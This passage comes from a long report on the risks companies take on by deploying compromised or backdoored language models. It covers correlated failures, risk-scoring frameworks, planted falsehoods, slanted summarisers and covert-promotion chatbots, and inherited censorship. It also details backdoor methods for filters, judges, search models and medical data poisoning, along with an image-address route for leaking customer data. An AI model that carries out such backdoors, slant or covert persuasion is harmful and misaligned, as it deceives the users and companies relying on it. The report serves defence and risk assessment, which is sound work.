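The average can also be too high. If a backdoor responds only to a rare phrase that the attacker has no way to send to a particular company, it may never harm that company. It therefore makes sense to estimate accidental harm and the worst plausible attack separately. The formula is still likely to miss some attacks, because it counts bad outputs one at a time. Chu notes that agents can cause harm by combining actions that are each permitted, such as reading a customer list and then sending an email.

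### Copies that fail together

The formula gives the expected number of failures but doesn't show whether they are likely to happen at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. The expected number of failures is one, whatever models they use. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 companies fail in the same month is practically zero, but it is 1% if they all run the same backdoored model and one event triggers every copy. The standard deviation of the number of failures also rises from about 1 to about 10. An insurer that could easily pay one claim a month might not survive a hundred, and a company whose main and backup suppliers use the same model may lose both at once.

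Many models are derived from the same base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, about 90%, came from 161 base models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to applications in several sectors, including healthcare and finance.

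Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, so a model built from a compromised one may not inherit the whole fault. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles, the attack success rate fell to about 40%, and the model classified ordinary articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%). Faults may also pass to models that share no weights with the original. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines how weaknesses in a large model can carry over to smaller models trained to imitate it.

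Even models from different companies tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Such close agreement might be a sign of an undisclosed shared origin.

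They also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so the agreement between models is not necessarily all error. But it means that an applicant whom one firm's model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere.

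A second model may therefore be a weaker check than it seems. If two reviewers each catch half of the nine bad outputs and their misses are independent, 2.25 get through on average. If they miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and 4.5 get through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that shared misses are likely when one model writes software, defends it and tests it. It cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 224 programming problems and twelve models, in which a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about teams of agents, which can all fail on the same input if they share a base model.

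Buying models from several suppliers helps more against tampering than against ordinary mistakes. In experiments with trading agents, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. But if someone adds a backdoor by altering one developer's weights, an unrelated model will not respond to the trigger and could catch the bad output. That protection is weaker if the attacker has planted poisoned text on web pages that both developers collected.

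### Why the label on an application can mislead

Ranking the risk of applications by type, with content tools at the bottom and agents at the top, can be misleading. The invoice checker may have begun as a tool that summarised invoices for clerks, which most people would call a content tool. Later, someone connected the summaries to the payment software to save time. The model still wrote the same summaries, but a wrong one could now cause the software to pay a stranger.

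Google's *Risks*, part of its security guidance for AI, uses the term "insecure model output" for text that goes to another system or a user without proper checks, such as a promotional email containing a link to malware. A summary can also cause harm even when a person reads it before acting on it. NIST warns that invented details in a summary of patient records could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. The doctor is meant to catch such errors, but may be reading the summary because there is no time to read the records.

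The label "agent" can also make an application sound more dangerous than it is. An agent that works in an isolated test environment, or can only rearrange meetings, may do less damage than a chatbot that gives the public medical advice. Many products don't fit one label, because the same assistant drafts an email, ranks the replies and sends an answer. Labels are useful for describing typical problems, but judging a particular application requires tracing where its output goes, and doing so again whenever a new program starts reading that output.

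### How published frameworks treat authority

OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists, ranks the top ten risks for applications that use language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its latest ranking against thousands of real incidents and put excessive agency, meaning more power to act than is safe, third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks next, then poisoning, with improper output handling last. The invoice attack could involve all four of these risks. The list covers common problems across the industry, so a company can't use it to decide which of its own applications needs attention first.

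The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) proposes scoring each system by multiplying its criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact, where impact is the greatest plausible harm from one incident. A low-risk content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 48. Because the factors are multiplied, a company can lower the whole score by restricting one of them, such as the agent's permissions. The method starts from the worst outcome that a mistake or misuse could cause, which suits deliberate attacks better than an average does. However, none of the four factors directly measures how easily an outsider could supply a trigger.

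OWASP also has a scoring system for flaws in agents, called AIVSS. It begins with B, the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on a standard scale for software, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

Score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the total for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, and M on how good the safeguards are. A database flaw with a severity of 8.0 would stay at 8.0 in a passive reporting tool with none of the ten features, but would rise to 9.7 in an agent with F = 9, the usual T of 0.97 and no safeguards. The score for a minor flaw can rise much more, for example from 2.1 to 7.1 if F is 6.5. In such cases OWASP recommends restricting the agent over patching the flaw, which is useful advice for a backdoored model because its user may be unable to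 repair the weights.

Strong safeguards can lower an AIVSS score by at most 33%, a limit that OWASP calls provisional. But in the simple estimate above, a check that catches 99.9% of bad outputs lets through a hundredth as many as one that catches 90%. AIVSS scores rank flaws by priority and don't measure loss, so OWASP warns against averaging them. A company that compares only the scores could therefore overlook a large difference between two safeguards that both count as strong.

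IMDA's framework covers more of what matters for a compromised model, though it has no formula. Its factors include whether an action is reversible, whether the agent has contact with outside systems and whether another company supplies it. One of its case studies shows how hard these factors are to apply. Dayos, a firm that automates office work, sorted its IT support requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review was. An agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. An engineer must approve the agent's proposals for the next 30%, and the agent handles none of the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

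The lowest tier includes password resets, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. That is fair for an honest mistake, since the agent can reset the password again. But if a compromised model gave an intruder access to someone's account, a second reset would not recover files the intruder had already copied. The agent asks the user to confirm each proposal, but this might not prevent the intrusion because the user could be the intruder.

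## Content tools: errors, slant and loss of reputation

A content tool writes, summarises, translates or answers customers, but it cannot take actions such as resetting a password or paying an invoice. A faulty one therefore does most of its harm through readers who believe the text, repeat it or publish it under their own name. Readers who notice the fault can prevent this harm.

Readers will notice bad writing, but faults that leave the writing fluent are harder to catch. A careless fine-tune or crude compression can make a model clumsy and repetitive, and a saboteur could do the same on purpose. The owner can see the problem and switch to another model, so the harm is mostly wasted time, which can be substantial. If a tool writes 250,000 summaries a day and poor wording delays each summary's reader by ten seconds, readers lose about 700 hours a day in total.

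### Planted falsehoods

In 2023 the firm Mithril Security uploaded a model to Hugging Face that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It was otherwise a working copy of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin write in *PoisonGPT* that they made the change with Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for changing a single fact in a model without retraining it.

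A language model contains many tables of weights, and the method treats one of them, W, as a store of facts. When the input k represents a subject, such as the first man on the moon, the output Wk carries what the model has learned about it. The editor works out the output v that would lead to the answer "Yuri Gagarin", then replaces the table with:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)aᵀ

The vector a is chosen so that aᵀk = 1, which makes W′k equal to v, so the subject now produces the planted answer. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) times aᵀx, and a is also chosen to keep this change close to zero for typical inputs.

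Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and the models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is limited evidence that benchmarks miss planted falsehoods, because ToxiGen doesn't test history. But a broad factual test would be little better at detecting one. In a test of 500 questions, one planted falsehood lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, and only if the test includes a question about it.

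Mithril Security uploaded the model under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, the firm warned on the model's page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the upload after the firm disclosed the trick. The firm was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to advertise the danger.

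Most history teachers would spot the error in the Gagarin answer. A falsehood does more damage when readers have no reason to check it, as with a wrong refund deadline or support phone number.

### Slant that leaves quality scores intact

An editor can check a false date against a source. Slant is harder to identify because an article can have many acceptable summaries, some more favorable than others. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to produce favorable summaries only when the text mentioned a chosen name. The attacker doesn't need to write or alter the articles, since any journalist who mentions the name supplies the trigger.

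Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov poisoned a summariser by using a second model, which classifies text as positive or negative, to guide its training. They copied each training article and its summary, and replaced a name in both with the trigger. The summariser wrote its own summary of the altered article, the second model scored the tone, and training adjusted the summariser's weights towards a positive score. The usual method would have been to collect many articles about, say, a new politician and pair each with a flattering summary, but in 2021 somebody would have had to write those summaries by hand.

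There was one technical difficulty. At each position a summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and picking a single word breaks the chain of calculation that training relies on. They got around this by giving the second model a weighted average of all the words' numerical representations. The quantity that training reduced was:

L = αA + (1 − α)P + (αA* + (1 − α)N)/c

A measures the error in summaries of ordinary articles, compared with human-written ones, and A* does the same for articles that contain the trigger. P is large when a summary of a triggering article isn't positive. N pushes summaries of ordinary articles towards the opposite tone, so that they don't pick up the slant. The number α sets the balance between accuracy and tone, and c, which was 4 for summaries, reduces the weight of the last two terms.

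Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the altered model on BBC articles using ROUGE-1, a score based on how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The original model scored 41.7. The altered model scored 41.9 on ordinary articles and 40.2 on articles with the trigger. But 65.3% of the altered model's summaries of articles with the trigger were positive, compared with 41.2% for the original.

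One of their examples shows why the score barely moved. Both models summarised a report about a lion that had escaped from a South African park. The altered model called it "a badass lion" and scored 48.5, slightly more than the original's 47.6. The adjective was one word out of 13, and the rest matched the human summary about as well as before. A translation model with a negative slant described the same lion as "disgraced". Someone who can't read the original language would have no way to question that word.

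The attack didn't always work this well. On a large collection of news from 38 publishers, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points and the ROUGE-1 score fell by 3.7. On patents, the share of ordinary summaries with a positive tone dropped from 83.6% to 44.3%, apparently because the effect of N was too strong. Anyone comparing the two models would have noticed the drop.

The summariser in these experiments had 140 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models. The attack is easier in 2026, because an attacker can have a chatbot write thousands of flattering summaries, or can simply add an instruction to a capable model's chat template to describe a particular company favourably.

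A tool's owner can look for this slant by swapping different names into a set of articles and comparing the tone. With 100 articles for each name, the 25-point gap on the BBC articles would be more than three times its standard error, so it would rarely arise by chance. The test only works if it includes the name the slant affects, and a news agency might test the main political parties but miss a mining company. Reading a few summaries is not enough, because models that nobody has tampered with also shift the emphasis of what they summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) studies these shifts.

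### Covert promotion

A slanted tool can also sell things. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

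| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the concealed version, only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, which included Qwen, DeepSeek and American models.

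The chatbots did much of this by criticising the alternatives. When openly promoting books, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached caveats to the books they were not promoting. Conversations with more of those caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the caveats, so they can't be sure that the caveats were the cause. An auditor who checks only the praise for a favoured product could miss the caveats about its competitors.

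The researchers slanted the chatbot with instructions, not by altering its weights. The experiment measures how buyers respond to a slanted assistant, whoever slanted it, but gives little evidence of how hard it is to train that behaviour into a model. The stakes were also low, since participants were choosing a book that cost between $3 and $10. They chose from descriptions the chatbot wrote, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Someone buying a car or accounting software would probably read more widely.

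### Inherited censorship

The slant in some models comes from the developer. In China, companies must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before launching it to the public, and they had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by the Central European institute CEIAS. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the questions and the Western ones refused 0% to 3%.

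A slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The answer was entirely positive and covered renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction, while Pew Research Center polling showed that views of China around the world were broadly negative but improving. Each point in such an answer may be true, so a student who asks a Qwen-based tool for a briefing could come away with a wrong impression without having read a false statement.

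In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on new research into Qwen, which companies including Airbnb and Uber use. The model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests.

American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus favoured Beijing's view more when questioned in Chinese than in English. Language can also have the opposite effect. In tests highlighted by Willison (2024), the older Qwen 2 refused over 80% fewer questions in Chinese than in English. A company that tests a model only in English may therefore learn little about the answers its Chinese-speaking customers in Taipei will receive.

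The base model's name isn't a reliable guide either. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen models. Fine-tuning may have removed the censorship from some of them, as appeared to happen with the Dolphin versions of Qwen 2 in the tests that Willison described. Chinese chatbot services also filter text outside the model, and those filters don't come with downloaded weights. A useful test therefore uses the exact model a company plans to run, in its customers' languages and on subjects they are likely to raise. A publisher of school textbooks should care what its model leaves out about Tiananmen Square, even though a recipe site may reasonably not.

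### How much a slanted tool changes beliefs

A model can produce slanted text without persuading anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the normal chatbot. The second had a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third used the normal chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their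 view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinions were treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero.

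Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic related to work and money, paid people to have ten conversations a week and later added prompts about economics to the home page. Four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. The argument also had little effect when it did appear. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives a rough estimate of the effect on those it reached. Velez and colleagues put this at 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

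These results are good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views by dropping hints, at least when the hints come from its instructions. They are much weaker evidence about a slanted summariser. Someone who asks for a summary of an article about a politician has already raised the subject, so the slant reaches them every time, and it can affect the whole summary rather than a passing remark. But a summary doesn't answer the reader's objections, as the openly persuasive chatbot could.

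A smaller experiment in the same project comes closer to this case. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues told participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. Among 2,922 people, the favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times the covert effect on basic income and less than half the effect of the open argument. It seems a better guess than either headline figure for a tool whose users ask about the slanted subject, although nobody in the experiment was reading a summary.

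Product advice is different again, because a buyer has to choose something and may have no existing opinion. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the concealed chatbot led about 18 more people in every hundred to pick a sponsored book than the search page did. We can't compare this directly with the result of 1 point on basic income, because one experiment counted choices between unfamiliar books and the other measured political views. A manager who asks an assistant to compare three suppliers is in much the same position as the book buyers, and a slanted answer could win a supplier the contract without changing anyone's other beliefs.

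Direct falsehoods can be persuasive too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief substantially, and those that argued against it were not consistently more persuasive. Later corrections reversed the effect, so a company that finds a fault in its content tool may be able to correct the false beliefs it caused, provided it recorded who received the bad text and can still reach them.

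### Airbnb's customer support

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb had told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Airbnb fine-tuned the second model for this task. In August, PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) had reported that Airbnb's assistant resolves nearly 45% of customer inquiries.

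These figures describe how much Airbnb uses the models. They aren't evidence of harm, but they help identify where a fault would matter. A guest who gets a wrong answer from the assistant can complain, but a support worker who reads a summary may never open the case behind it, so a missing detail could decide the outcome without anyone knowing. If one summary in a thousand left out something important, 250 cases a day would be affected.

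Political censorship would probably affect few of these conversations, although a traveller might well ask whether a protest in Hong Kong is a reason to cancel. A deliberate backdoor would be more worrying because outsiders can write to customer support. In principle, a dishonest host could profit from a model that plays down every complaint mentioning the host's property, and guests would trigger this behaviour simply by complaining about the property. But the host would first have to get the behaviour into Airbnb's copy of the model, which is much harder than triggering it.

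The House committees accepted that running Qwen on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. It also means Alibaba can't read the conversations, replace the model overnight or cut off access to a copy Airbnb already has.

But the weights behave the same way whether they run in Virginia or Hangzhou. If they contain a slant, a gap or a backdoor, Airbnb has downloaded it too, and fine-tuning may or may not have weakened it. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions. Airbnb runs the models on a service provider's infrastructure, so it also has to trust that provider with the files and the conversations.

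### Harm from bad output and from a model's origin

A company can lose its reputation over what its model writes. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Subtler slant can also put people off. In their experiment, the group given a covertly slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated its own, and was a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

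A company can also lose its reputation over where a model came from, even if the model's answers are all correct. The House committees used Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies in a report that compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Smalley (2026) noted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three had immediately replied to a request for comment. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the companies had broken the law. Anysphere had already faced questions about which model it used as the base for Composer 2.

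The remedies have little in common. Better testing would help to prevent an episode like Grok's, but it would not have kept Airbnb out of the House report. In a case like Airbnb's, it helps to know which models the company runs, be ready to explain why it uses them, and perhaps tell customers before the press does. A company that can't name its base model is in a worse position because it can't deny a false rumour about it. Switching models afterwards may be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

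Disclosure can change how people judge something they already have. After their experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been promoted and let them choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

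### Links, commands and private data

Some text can do more than mislead the reader. A link in a customer service reply can lead to a page that steals passwords, and customers have good reason to trust it because it comes from the company. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a model to insert such links just by editing its chat template. Commands are even riskier for anyone who copies them into a computer, and the model only has to write the command and describe it as a fix. The attacker behind the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face was counting on users to copy commands in this way.

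Private data can also leak through the reply. A compromised support model could end its message with an instruction to display a tiny image whose web address contains the customer's name and booking number. If the chat window loads images automatically, the customer's browser sends those details to whoever controls the address. This works even if the server running the model has no internet access, so hosting the model locally does not prevent this leak.

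The company can block that route by letting the chat window load images and links only from approved addresses. A fraudster's telephone number would still get through because it is plain text, and a customer who calls it may read out a card number.

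## Tools that classify, score and rank: wrong decisions that look normal

Some models produce only a label, a score or a ranking, so they can't output a false phone number or a slanted paragraph. But when a moderation filter wrongly marks a post as "allowed", the label looks the same as a correct one.

Someone who tampers with such a model usually wants it to pass or fail one kind of input and handle everything else as before. A spammer, for example, would want a spam filter to admit only spam that carries a secret mark, such as an odd pair of characters in the first line, because the owner would soon replace a filter that let all spam through.

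Suppose a company tests a filter on 10,000 messages and it sorts 9,900 correctly, an accuracy of 99%. An altered version makes the same 100 mistakes but also admits every message with the attacker's mark. Nobody else uses the mark, so the test set contains no marked messages and the altered version also scores 99%. The attacker then sends 200 marked messages a day to a service that handles a million. If the original filter would have stopped 198 of them, daily accuracy falls from 99% to 98.98%, while the share of the attacker's messages that get through rises from 1% to 100%.

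### From road signs to language models

Attackers interfered with the training of filters long before language models became common. Some fed spam filters data that made them block legitimate mail. Researchers also showed that "allergy attacks" could make Autograph, a system for detecting network attacks, learn to flag harmless traffic. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reviews this earlier work and describes a less noticeable attack, in which the model keeps its normal accuracy.

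Gu and his co-authors start from the idea of two neural networks working side by side. One does the normal job, the other detects the mark, and a final step gives the attacker's answer if the mark is present. An attacker who trains a model for a customer can't add a second network, because the customer has specified the design. But the researchers found that a single network could learn both jobs from ordinary examples mixed with marked examples with the wrong labels.

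The first test used a network that reads handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. It covered all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and over 99.9% of digits with the trigger received the label the attacker wanted.

They then trained a network to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. It misread 90% to 94% of marked stop signs this way, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. But in the worst case, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed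 it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs. The retrained network recognised 74.9% of unmarked signs, slightly more than one built from a clean original (72.7%), but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the researchers strengthened the connections to the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on unmarked signs. The drop on unmarked signs would make the tampering easier to notice.

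### Judges and search models

Language models now often grade the work of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists uses for these "judges" including reinforcement learning, safety filtering and comparing models. If a company chooses between three suppliers' models by having a judge score their answers, anyone who controls the judge can influence the purchase.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) backdoored a judge model that scores answers from 1 to 5. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of its training examples and changed the scores of those examples to 5. They also trained a second model, representing a dishonest supplier's, to include "cf" in every answer. On 80 test questions, this second model's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9, while GPT-4o-mini, used as an independent judge, gave the answers an average of 1.6. *BadJudge* also applies similar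 methods to a safety filter, which labels requests as harmful or harmless, and to a reranker, which sorts documents by relevance.

Search models are open to the same kind of attack. A typical search model turns the question into a list of numbers, q, and each document into another list, d. It scores each document by q·d, the sum of the products of matching entries, and puts the highest-scoring documents first. An attacker can train the model so that a trigger in the question moves q towards the list for a document the attacker has chosen.

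*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary grammatical mistakes as the trigger. The researchers added mistakes to both the question and the correct passage in some training examples. Every question still had its right answer, so a reviewer would have found nothing mislabelled, but the model learned to match questions containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes. The researchers then added 10,000 passages with mistakes to a collection of 21 million, after which an ungrammatical question about a Harry Potter actor could bring up an advert for a skirt.

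In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained a search model to return a document about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". The document was already in the collection, so they did not need to add anything. An AI assistant then used the model to answer questions, searching as many times as it needed.

| Altered model | Training data poisoned | Result with the trigger | Normal performance |
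|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Tong and colleagues) | 10% | Top score for 94% of answers, up from 0% | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini 45.0%, up from 42.5% |
| Same judge, less poison | 1% | Top score for 81% of answers | About 5 points lower |
| Safety filter (Tong and colleagues) | 10% | 83% of harmful requests labelled harmless, up from 45% | 92.7% before and after |
| Reranker (Tong and colleagues) | 10% | Planted document first for 96.9% of searches | Ranking score 0.205, down from 0.226 |
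| Search, grammar trigger (Long and colleagues) | 20% | Planted passage in top five for 9% to 52% of questions | Within about 1 point |
| Search, "author" trigger (Xu and colleagues) | 9% | Chosen document in top three in every search for at least 99.8% of questions | Answer score 0.3 to 2.4 points lower |

All these results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers altered the models themselves and usually supplied the trigger. The safety filter was already missing 45% of the harmful requests in the test, so the backdoor did not quite double its failures. The judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini less than half the time even before the attack. Small changes in that agreement mean little because the test had only 80 answers, and each one shifts the rate by 1.25 percentage points.

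The judge's high scores also depended on how much control the attacker had. In the experiments above, Tong and colleagues chose which examples to poison and changed their scores, as someone who publishes a poisoned judge could do. They also tested a weaker attacker, who can post text online but can't choose how anyone grades it. This attacker could only add "cf" to answers that already had top scores, and the supplier's average rose from 1.3 to just 2.3. Two subtler triggers, based on writing style and sentence structure, did not raise it at all. Downloading a judge from a stranger therefore looks riskier than using one whose developer may have collected some poisoned web pages.

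The search experiments raise a different worry, that users can set off the backdoor by accident. In another version of their attack, Xu and colleagues trained the search model to rank useful documents lower when the trigger was present. On 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain the word "author", the assistant's answers scored 14 to 35 points lower, out of 100, than with the original search model. The grammar trigger would probably most affect people writing in a second language, and a company that tested the model only on well-written questions would miss the problem.

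The cathedral attack did leave a clue. The document about the Italian cathedral turned up for about 2% of ordinary questions, although the original search model had never returned it. Someone reading the search logs might have noticed that it kept appearing.

A faulty scoring or search model can also affect other models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes backdoors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to produce whatever scores well, so it can pick up the backdoor and keep it after the developer has discarded the reward model. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a compromised search model for code nearly doubled the rate at which a separate language model wrote vulnerable programs.

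*DisarmRAG* (2025) points out that an attacker could spread a search model like this by publishing it on a hub and promoting it. A different file format would make the flagged sentiment classifier safer, but not this search model.

One promising repair is to average the weights of a backdoored judge with those of another judge built from the same base model. When Tong and colleagues did this, the share of triggered answers that received the top score fell from 94% to zero, even though the other judge also had a backdoor. The repair requires a second suitable model, and one laboratory success is little reason to trust a model from an unknown source.

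### Poisoned medical models

Doctors have begun to use language models to help with diagnosis and treatment, where a planted error could injure someone. In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment by Alber and colleagues on how easily an attacker could plant one. They added false, AI-written medical articles to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Changing as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where team member Eric Oermann works.

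Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles they needed cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, although some of those errors would presumably have occurred anyway. The attack needed no secret trigger, so any patient or doctor who asked about vaccines might get a false answer. The standard medical benchmarks still did not reveal which models had been trained on the false articles.

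The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison the same share of the data, 0.001%, which is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but their poison relied on a rare trigger. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with many accurate articles, so the number needed may well grow with the training set.

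Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give its F1 score as 85.7%. This score combines R, the share of harmful passages caught, with P, the share of alarms that are correct:

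F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

With a recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857, the check's precision is about 0.80. For every 1,000 harmful passages, it would catch 919, miss 81 and raise about 225 false alarms. In a hospital where harmful passages are much rarer than in the simulation, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The physician Carew calls the study's use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. A later paper from October 2025, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, examines two other routes of attack, misleading instructions and poisoned fine-tuning data. An earlier version, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, found that harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned data grew, while scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

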